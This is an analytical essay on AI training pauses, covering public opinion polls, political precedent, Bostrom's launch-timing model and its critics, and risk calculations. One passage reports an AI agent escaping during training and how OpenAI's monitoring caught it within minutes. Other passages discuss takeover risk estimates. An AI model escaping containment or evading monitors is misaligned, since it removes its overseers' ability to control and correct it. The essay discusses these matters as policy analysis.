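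Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the same two surveys, so the steady answer on regulation doesn't just mean that people give the same answers every time.

Quinnipiac University asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55 per cent expected more harm, up sharply from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share was 53 per cent in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, after OpenAI's first halt.

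| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March) | 68% (June–July) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| AI is advancing or developing too fast | 63% (February) | 64% (September) |

The last row is weaker evidence because it combines two different polls. The February figure is from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which recorded 16 per cent as unsure. The September figure is from an AP-NORC poll in which almost everyone chose an answer, reported by Ortutay and Sanders in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Excluding unsure respondents would raise Pew's figure to 75 per cent, which would suggest a fall of 11 points between the two polls. A YouGov poll reported by TechRadar in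 May found 71 per cent. Differences in the questions could explain all of this variation, so the row can't establish either stability or decline.

The polls also don't measure the effect of the halts alone. Respondents had also heard about the incidents that caused the halts and, by late September, about Amodei's call for a slower pace. Many had probably never heard that OpenAI stopped training, since ChatGPT kept working throughout.

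Support for a pause also depends on which alternatives a poll offers. An October poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found just under two thirds of Americans in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped. A failed pause might turn many of these people against pausing but leave them in favour of other limits. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

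### Spent political will and party opposition

Popular support doesn't guarantee that politicians will act twice. A compulsory one-year pause would need the support of a president or a majority in Congress, who would have to overcome opposition from some of the world's richest companies and address the fear that China would pull ahead. The people who won that fight might not want another if the first pause ended without an alignment solution. Legislators could also treat the problem as dealt with during the pause and move on to other issues.

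Covid-19 gives this worry some support. American states closed schools and businesses in 2020, and by September 2021 at least 26 of them had passed laws weakening the powers of public health officials, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. Burdensome precautions made later ones harder even though the danger was real, as the disease had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans by then. People resented the restrictions themselves, and the resentment followed party lines.

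A pause on training would affect ordinary people far less. Schools would stay open, and the AI people already use would keep running. The losses would fall first on AI companies, their investors and the builders of data centres, which many voters already oppose. That makes a mass backlash less likely, at least during a short pause. A long pause could bring falling share prices or news of Chinese models overtaking American ones, which would make opponents' arguments much more persuasive.

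Republican and Democratic voters have not moved further apart on AI regulation so far. In the Annenberg surveys, the share who wanted more regulation rose from 53 to 58 per cent among Republicans and from 77 to 80 per cent among Democrats, so the wide gap between them either stayed about the same or narrowed slightly. A June poll in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found negligible differences between the parties on keeping powerful AI under human control. Republican opposition to local data centres rose from 39 to 54 per cent in the Annenberg surveys, under a Republican president who objects to slowing AI down.

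These attitudes could still harden. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans trusted AI to act in the public interest in late 2024, and that opinion has since shifted along party lines. By the summer of 2026, Democrats were the more pessimistic party in the Annenberg survey. Voters whose views of AI change this quickly may base their opinion of a pause on who imposes it. If one party passes a pause over the other's objections and it ends without results, the other can campaign on its failure. That would be harder if both parties had voted for it.

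### A first pause as a precedent

Supporters of an early pause expect it to make the next one easier, because it would be harder to argue that a pause is impossible to define, enforce or survive commercially. There would be written rules, people who had applied them, and companies that had stopped and restarted without going bankrupt. The recombinant DNA halt left behind a national advisory committee and review committees at research institutions, which still use such committees half a century later.

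OpenAI's two halts fit this view well. During and after the first, the company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools on its stronger models, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. When the agent escaped in September, the system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. The first halt therefore helped produce the evidence that led to the second, which the company called within six weeks of announcing the first. OpenAI has said it may pause again.

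The June restrictions were also followed by further caution. Two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed at the administration's request to temporarily limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers. Outside the industry, the news site Common Dreams reported a September call for a federal pause on AI models and data centre construction, on the grounds that competing companies would not slow down on their own. Companies' voluntary pauses had not convinced everyone that the problem was under control.

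But short halts may also set a precedent for restarting. After companies have halted, fixed a problem and resumed a few times, officials may expect every halt to end within weeks. A halt over a danger that takes longer to fix would then look like a failure after two months. Rivals also don't have to halt when one company does. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

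Suppose a later, well-founded halt would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and governments that had never paused before would agree to it half the time. A failed pause would add two percentage points of risk if it cut the chance of agreement to 40 per cent, and remove two if it set a precedent that raised the chance to 60 per cent. Nobody has measured either effect. The evidence from biology and from 2026 leans towards short halts with a definite cause making later halts more likely, but the Covid-19 laws are a warning that long and costly halts may make them less likely.

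People who call for a pause can affect which of these happens. They can give a probability instead of a flat prediction, as in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, and say beforehand that a quiet year will not settle whether the danger is real. They can also name the findings that would make them withdraw the warning. Someone who promises that a year's pause will solve alignment will find it much harder to justify a second year than someone who put the chance at one in three from the start.

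## What a delay leaves behind without a solution

A pause can end without solving alignment and still leave developers and governments better prepared. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says safe AI development depends on three things. Safety progress means learning to build more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation means measuring and forecasting how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint means being able to slow or steer development when safety requires it. A pause that falls short of a solution may still make some safety progress, and it may also improve risk evaluation and restraint.

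Carlsmith favors limits that apply at every new level of capability, with standards that developers can realistically meet and officials can adjust if rivals outside the system catch up. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. If part of this system of limits survives a failed pause, developers resume under closer supervision than they would have had without the pause.

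### Partial methods, tests and inspectors

A partial alignment method, such as one that catches most of an AI's harmful plans but misses some, could still matter a great deal. In Gan's scenario, a well-timed year of safety research lowers the risk by about 21 points even if the research is only a quarter as productive as assumed.

How much research gets done during a pause depends on how a company uses its staff. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a pause in which a company stops capability research, moves the researchers to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals don't pause too. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams and change the definition later as others join. If nobody joins, the company has lost time but gained some alignment research and a set of rules for pausing that have been used in practice.

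A pause also gives slow tests time to finish. For example, new models appeared before Anthropic's longer laboratory studies of biological risk were complete. If no stronger model appears for a year, researchers can finish such studies while the results still apply to the newest system. They may find that the system lacks a feared ability, or that it has the ability and they can demonstrate this to a sceptical official.

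Clear evidence of danger can change what rival governments want. Carlsmith argues that if racing is dangerous enough, the AI race may not be the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 per cent risk of extinction, but the eventual risk is 10 per cent if neither country rushes.

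Suppose a country values survival in sole control at 1 and survival with shared control at 0.6. If its rival waits and the country believes racing carries a 50 per cent risk, racing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.54, so it should wait too. If it believed the risk from racing was only 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.8 and it would race. A pause that produced convincing evidence of danger but no solution could therefore make the next agreement easier to reach.

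Existing AI stays in use during a pause on training, so schools, employers and courts keep adapting to it. Security teams also have time before stronger models arrive to repair the software flaws that current models can find. But people don't get used to the somewhat stronger systems that would have been released during that time without a pause, and Carlsmith counts this among the dangers of an overhang.

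Some safety work will not transfer to later systems. If developers had paused for years before the invention of the transformer, much of what they learned about older designs would have been useless for today's language models. One Plan A author therefore cares more about which systems researchers study, and how much help they get from AI, than about the length of a slowdown. Protection against theft, methods for inspecting data centres and auditor training depend less on how an AI works inside, so they are probably the most durable things a failed pause could leave behind.

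Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people worry far too much about stopping AI more than necessary. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. She adds that badly designed rules often just slow AI more than intended, which she sees as the less serious mistake.

Grace's argument is persuasive about the downsides of delay itself. It is weaker against the objection that a pause could make AI more dangerous later, for example by letting chips accumulate or by stopping only the careful developers. That harm would come from AI, so it can't count as a minor downside of too much caution.

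### What the extra years are worth

Even a pause that leaves the risk unchanged affects people alive now. They gain time if AI would have led to catastrophe, but some die sooner if AI-developed medicine would have saved them. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 40 per cent with or without a two-year delay. The average person gains 0.8 years, because the delay has a 40 per cent chance of postponing their death by two years. But they have a 0.9 per cent chance of dying during the delay when AI would otherwise have saved them. The delay lengthens the average life only if AI medicine would have given those people fewer than about 90 extra years.

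This threshold rises steeply with the risk, from about 15 years if the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent to about 13,000 years if it is 99 per cent. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone should therefore welcome even a delay in which nobody learns anything, while someone who expects AI to go well and cure ageing has good reason to object.

The loss would probably be smaller than these figures, because doctors and drug companies could go on using existing AI. Developers could also make up some of the lost time after the pause. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff period by only about five months. Critics who expect developers to catch up quickly after a pause should therefore expect a shorter delay to medicine.

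### Bostrom's argument for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of that outcome, launching immediately is better than never launching if:

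(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. But the choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. He sets the yearly death rate before a launch, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and the rate afterwards, m₁, at 1/1,400. If research reduces the remaining risk at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

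p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Until then, another year of research saves more expected life than the year's deaths take away. After that, further waiting does more harm than good. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Initial risk | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
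| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | None | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | Never launch | 36 years | 16 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |

In this model, a long wait makes sense only if the initial risk is high and research makes slow or moderate progress. If research is fast, most of the work is soon finished. If research achieves nothing, waiting lowers life expectancy unless the risk is above 97 per cent, so a pause that brings only delay is nearly always a mistake.

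In Bostrom's analysis, giving less weight to distant years of life favours a later launch, while a large improvement in quality of life favours an earlier one. People who are old, ill or poor gain more from an early launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gives their interests extra weight should therefore move faster.

In a more detailed model, safety research is most productive just after developers build a system that is ready to become superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. Progress is fastest for the first weeks or months, then slower but still rapid for about a year. Bostrom therefore recommends a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, in which developers move quickly to that point and then pause briefly before full deployment.

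If developers can also test the system, they should launch soon when it keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing. This works better than any fixed delay if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom's advice to pause late seems to conflict with Gan's finding that a late pause does more harm if nobody learns anything. The disagreement is mostly about how much researchers would learn. A late pause is better if working with the advanced system teaches them a great deal, but if it teaches them nothing, they have spent extra months living with a very dangerous AI. Bostrom considers that such systems might make the world more dangerous, but in his example the ordinary death rate only doubles.

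### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he is 65. The paper considers the interests of existing people like him, but he thinks the AI race threatens him more than ageing does.

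A critic in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, called the calculation technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy because it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The critic still expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view, all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible one.

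Leaving out future people greatly changes the result, and Carlsmith calls ignoring them in this context a glaring moral omission. For civilisation as a whole, the danger of waiting comes from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes that safe superintelligence might prevent. Ordinary deaths do not threaten civilisation's survival. Carlsmith uses a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent over a century.

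Bostrom's death rate is also too high for judging short delays. His own figure of about 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.75 per cent of the population a year, less than a third of the 2.5 per cent in his model. The model spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining lives, but most people alive today will not die for decades. A two-year delay therefore results in far fewer deaths than his formula implies.

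The formula's answer depends heavily on the background rate. In this example, the initial AI risk is 20 per cent and research reduces it by 10 per cent a year.

| Danger of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when AI risk falls to | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Actual death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Other threats to civilisation | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

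The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Nobody can expect research to progress steadily for 29 years, either. But the table shows that much of the apparent urgency comes from one simplifying assumption, even for someone who cares only about people alive now.

Carlsmith estimates that delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He considers this easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. A pause could easily meet that standard through partial methods and better tests without solving alignment. A two-year pause that achieved nothing would add about 0.2 percentage points of risk to civilisation from other threats, which is small compared with most of the possible effects of a bad resumption.

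Background risk may rise during a pause. Carlsmith gives the example of AI giving more people access to dangerous biology faster than defences improve. A pause on training would not remove existing models. Safe superintelligence might also bring new dangers, so its arrival would not necessarily end the background risk at once.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) also weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of launching too soon. Binder finds that humanity might reasonably accept an AI risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Leaders who think mainly of their own lifetimes could therefore end a pause earlier than humanity would want.

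### A pause that never ends

If a pause never ends, the world could lose the benefits of advanced AI altogether. In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. This could happen through an explicit ban, repeated extensions of a temporary pause, or safety rules too strict for any developer to meet. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear reactors, which became part of a complete phase-out.

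Barnett thinks a pause would naturally be extended because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. Governments may also keep postponing the end of the pause because they fear a sudden jump in capabilities from the overhang, which would make the eventual jump larger. Carlsmith warns supporters of restraint against demanding formal proof or near-complete consensus before development resumes. As long as waiting carries risks of its own, officials should compare those risks with what another year of research is likely to achieve.

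A long pause would also need stronger enforcement as training became cheaper. Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because any country that refuses to cooperate can profit. The profits from AI could be far greater, so he thinks an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. He would accept one to prevent a clearly imminent catastrophe but did not think the evidence in 2023 was strong enough. Carlsmith similarly worries mainly that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

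The same dispute came up in November 2026. In *DealBook AGI panel*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training, and that the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for a pause of a year or two, because frontier training still takes enormous data centres that inspectors can find. The objection becomes much more serious if algorithms keep improving until a small cluster of chips is enough to train a frontier model.

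Grace thinks there is little risk that AI development would never restart, because forever is a long time and people are unlikely to forget a technology that could benefit them so much. But Bostrom suggests that each generation of leaders might prefer to leave the dangerous launch to the next, even if every generation intended it to happen eventually. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or a single international body controlled the timing.

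A single pause is unlikely to face both a high risk of early collapse and a high risk of becoming permanent. A company that pauses alone will feel pressure to restart as soon as its rivals catch up. A strict global agreement is more likely to become permanent because nobody can easily leave it. Even so, such an agreement would probably be hard to keep going, given the estimate that Plan A has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or being seriously impaired within ten years.

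### A halt that ends the investment boom

Development might also fail to recover after a pause because funding has disappeared. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and rapidly rising investment. Wolajacy thinks that investors are easily frightened and that a boom is hard to restart once it loses momentum, and so expects a pause to cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding in which only better chips would drive progress.

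The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and thinks the present boom may be the best chance anyone will have to build it. The second claim assumes that a later generation couldn't raise the money again, even with cheaper chips and decades of experience with existing AI. Investors have returned after earlier AI winters, but the sums were much smaller then.

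An AI winter would also shrink the overhang, which weakens the main safety objection to a pause. Critics can reasonably fear either a sudden jump in capabilities or a winter, but the same pause is unlikely to cause both at full strength. A jump is more likely after a short pause and a winter after a long one.

### How the verdict depends on the risk without a pause

The harm a failed pause can do depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the pause. Forethought's critique of Plan A illustrates this with two cases. If an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to cause extinction, a faster one can add at most one percentage point. If the risk is only 10 per cent because shortages of compute would prevent an explosion, the chips that accumulate during a pause could raise it substantially.

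People who study AI disagree widely about this baseline. According to Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The AI Futures Project uses a 75 per cent risk of takeover at full speed in its worked example, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI consider disaster almost certain. People disagree about failed pauses partly because they disagree about how large this risk is.

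A simple example with invented numbers shows how often a pause can fail and still be worth trying. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 40 per cent without a pause, 10 per cent after a successful one and 50 per cent after a failed one. If f is the chance that the pause fails, it lowers the expected risk when:

10 × (1 − f) + 50 × f < 40

A pause lowers the expected risk if f, the chance that it ends without a solution, is below 75 per cent. That limit rises if a failed pause leaves behind anything useful. If better tests and partial methods cut the risk after a failed pause from 50 to 42 per cent, the limit becomes 94 per cent. If they cut it below 40 per cent, which is the risk without a pause, the pause lowers the risk whether it succeeds or fails.

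The next table repeats the calculation for two other baselines. In each case a successful pause removes about three quarters of the risk.

| Risk without a pause | After success | After failure | Highest failure rate at which pausing lowers risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 30% | 27% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| 99% | 25% | 100% | 99% |

At a baseline of 10 per cent, success removes only 7.5 points of risk while failure adds 20, so a supporter has to be fairly confident that the pause will work. At a baseline of 99 per cent, almost any chance of success is enough. But the 30 per cent in the first row is only an assumption. If failure raised the risk from 10 to 12 per cent, a pause could fail almost four times out of five and still be worth trying.

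How well governments run a slowdown may matter more than whether they have one. The Plan A author estimates the chance of a great future at 20 per cent with no slowdown, 50 per cent with a crude one and 95 per cent with a well-run one. Going from no slowdown to a crude one therefore adds 30 points, while going from a crude one to a well-run one adds 45. The crude version makes no exception for safety research because officials can't tell it from capability research.

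Both higher figures are for a slowdown that lasts the full ten years. Suppose half of all crude slowdowns collapsed and no collapse ever led to a great future. The overall chance of a great future would still be 25 per cent, slightly better than the 20 per cent with no slowdown. But this result depends on a pessimistic baseline. Suppose instead that the chance were 80 per cent with no slowdown and 90 per cent with a crude one that held. A crude slowdown with the same risk of collapse would then help only if the chance after a collapse were above 70 per cent.
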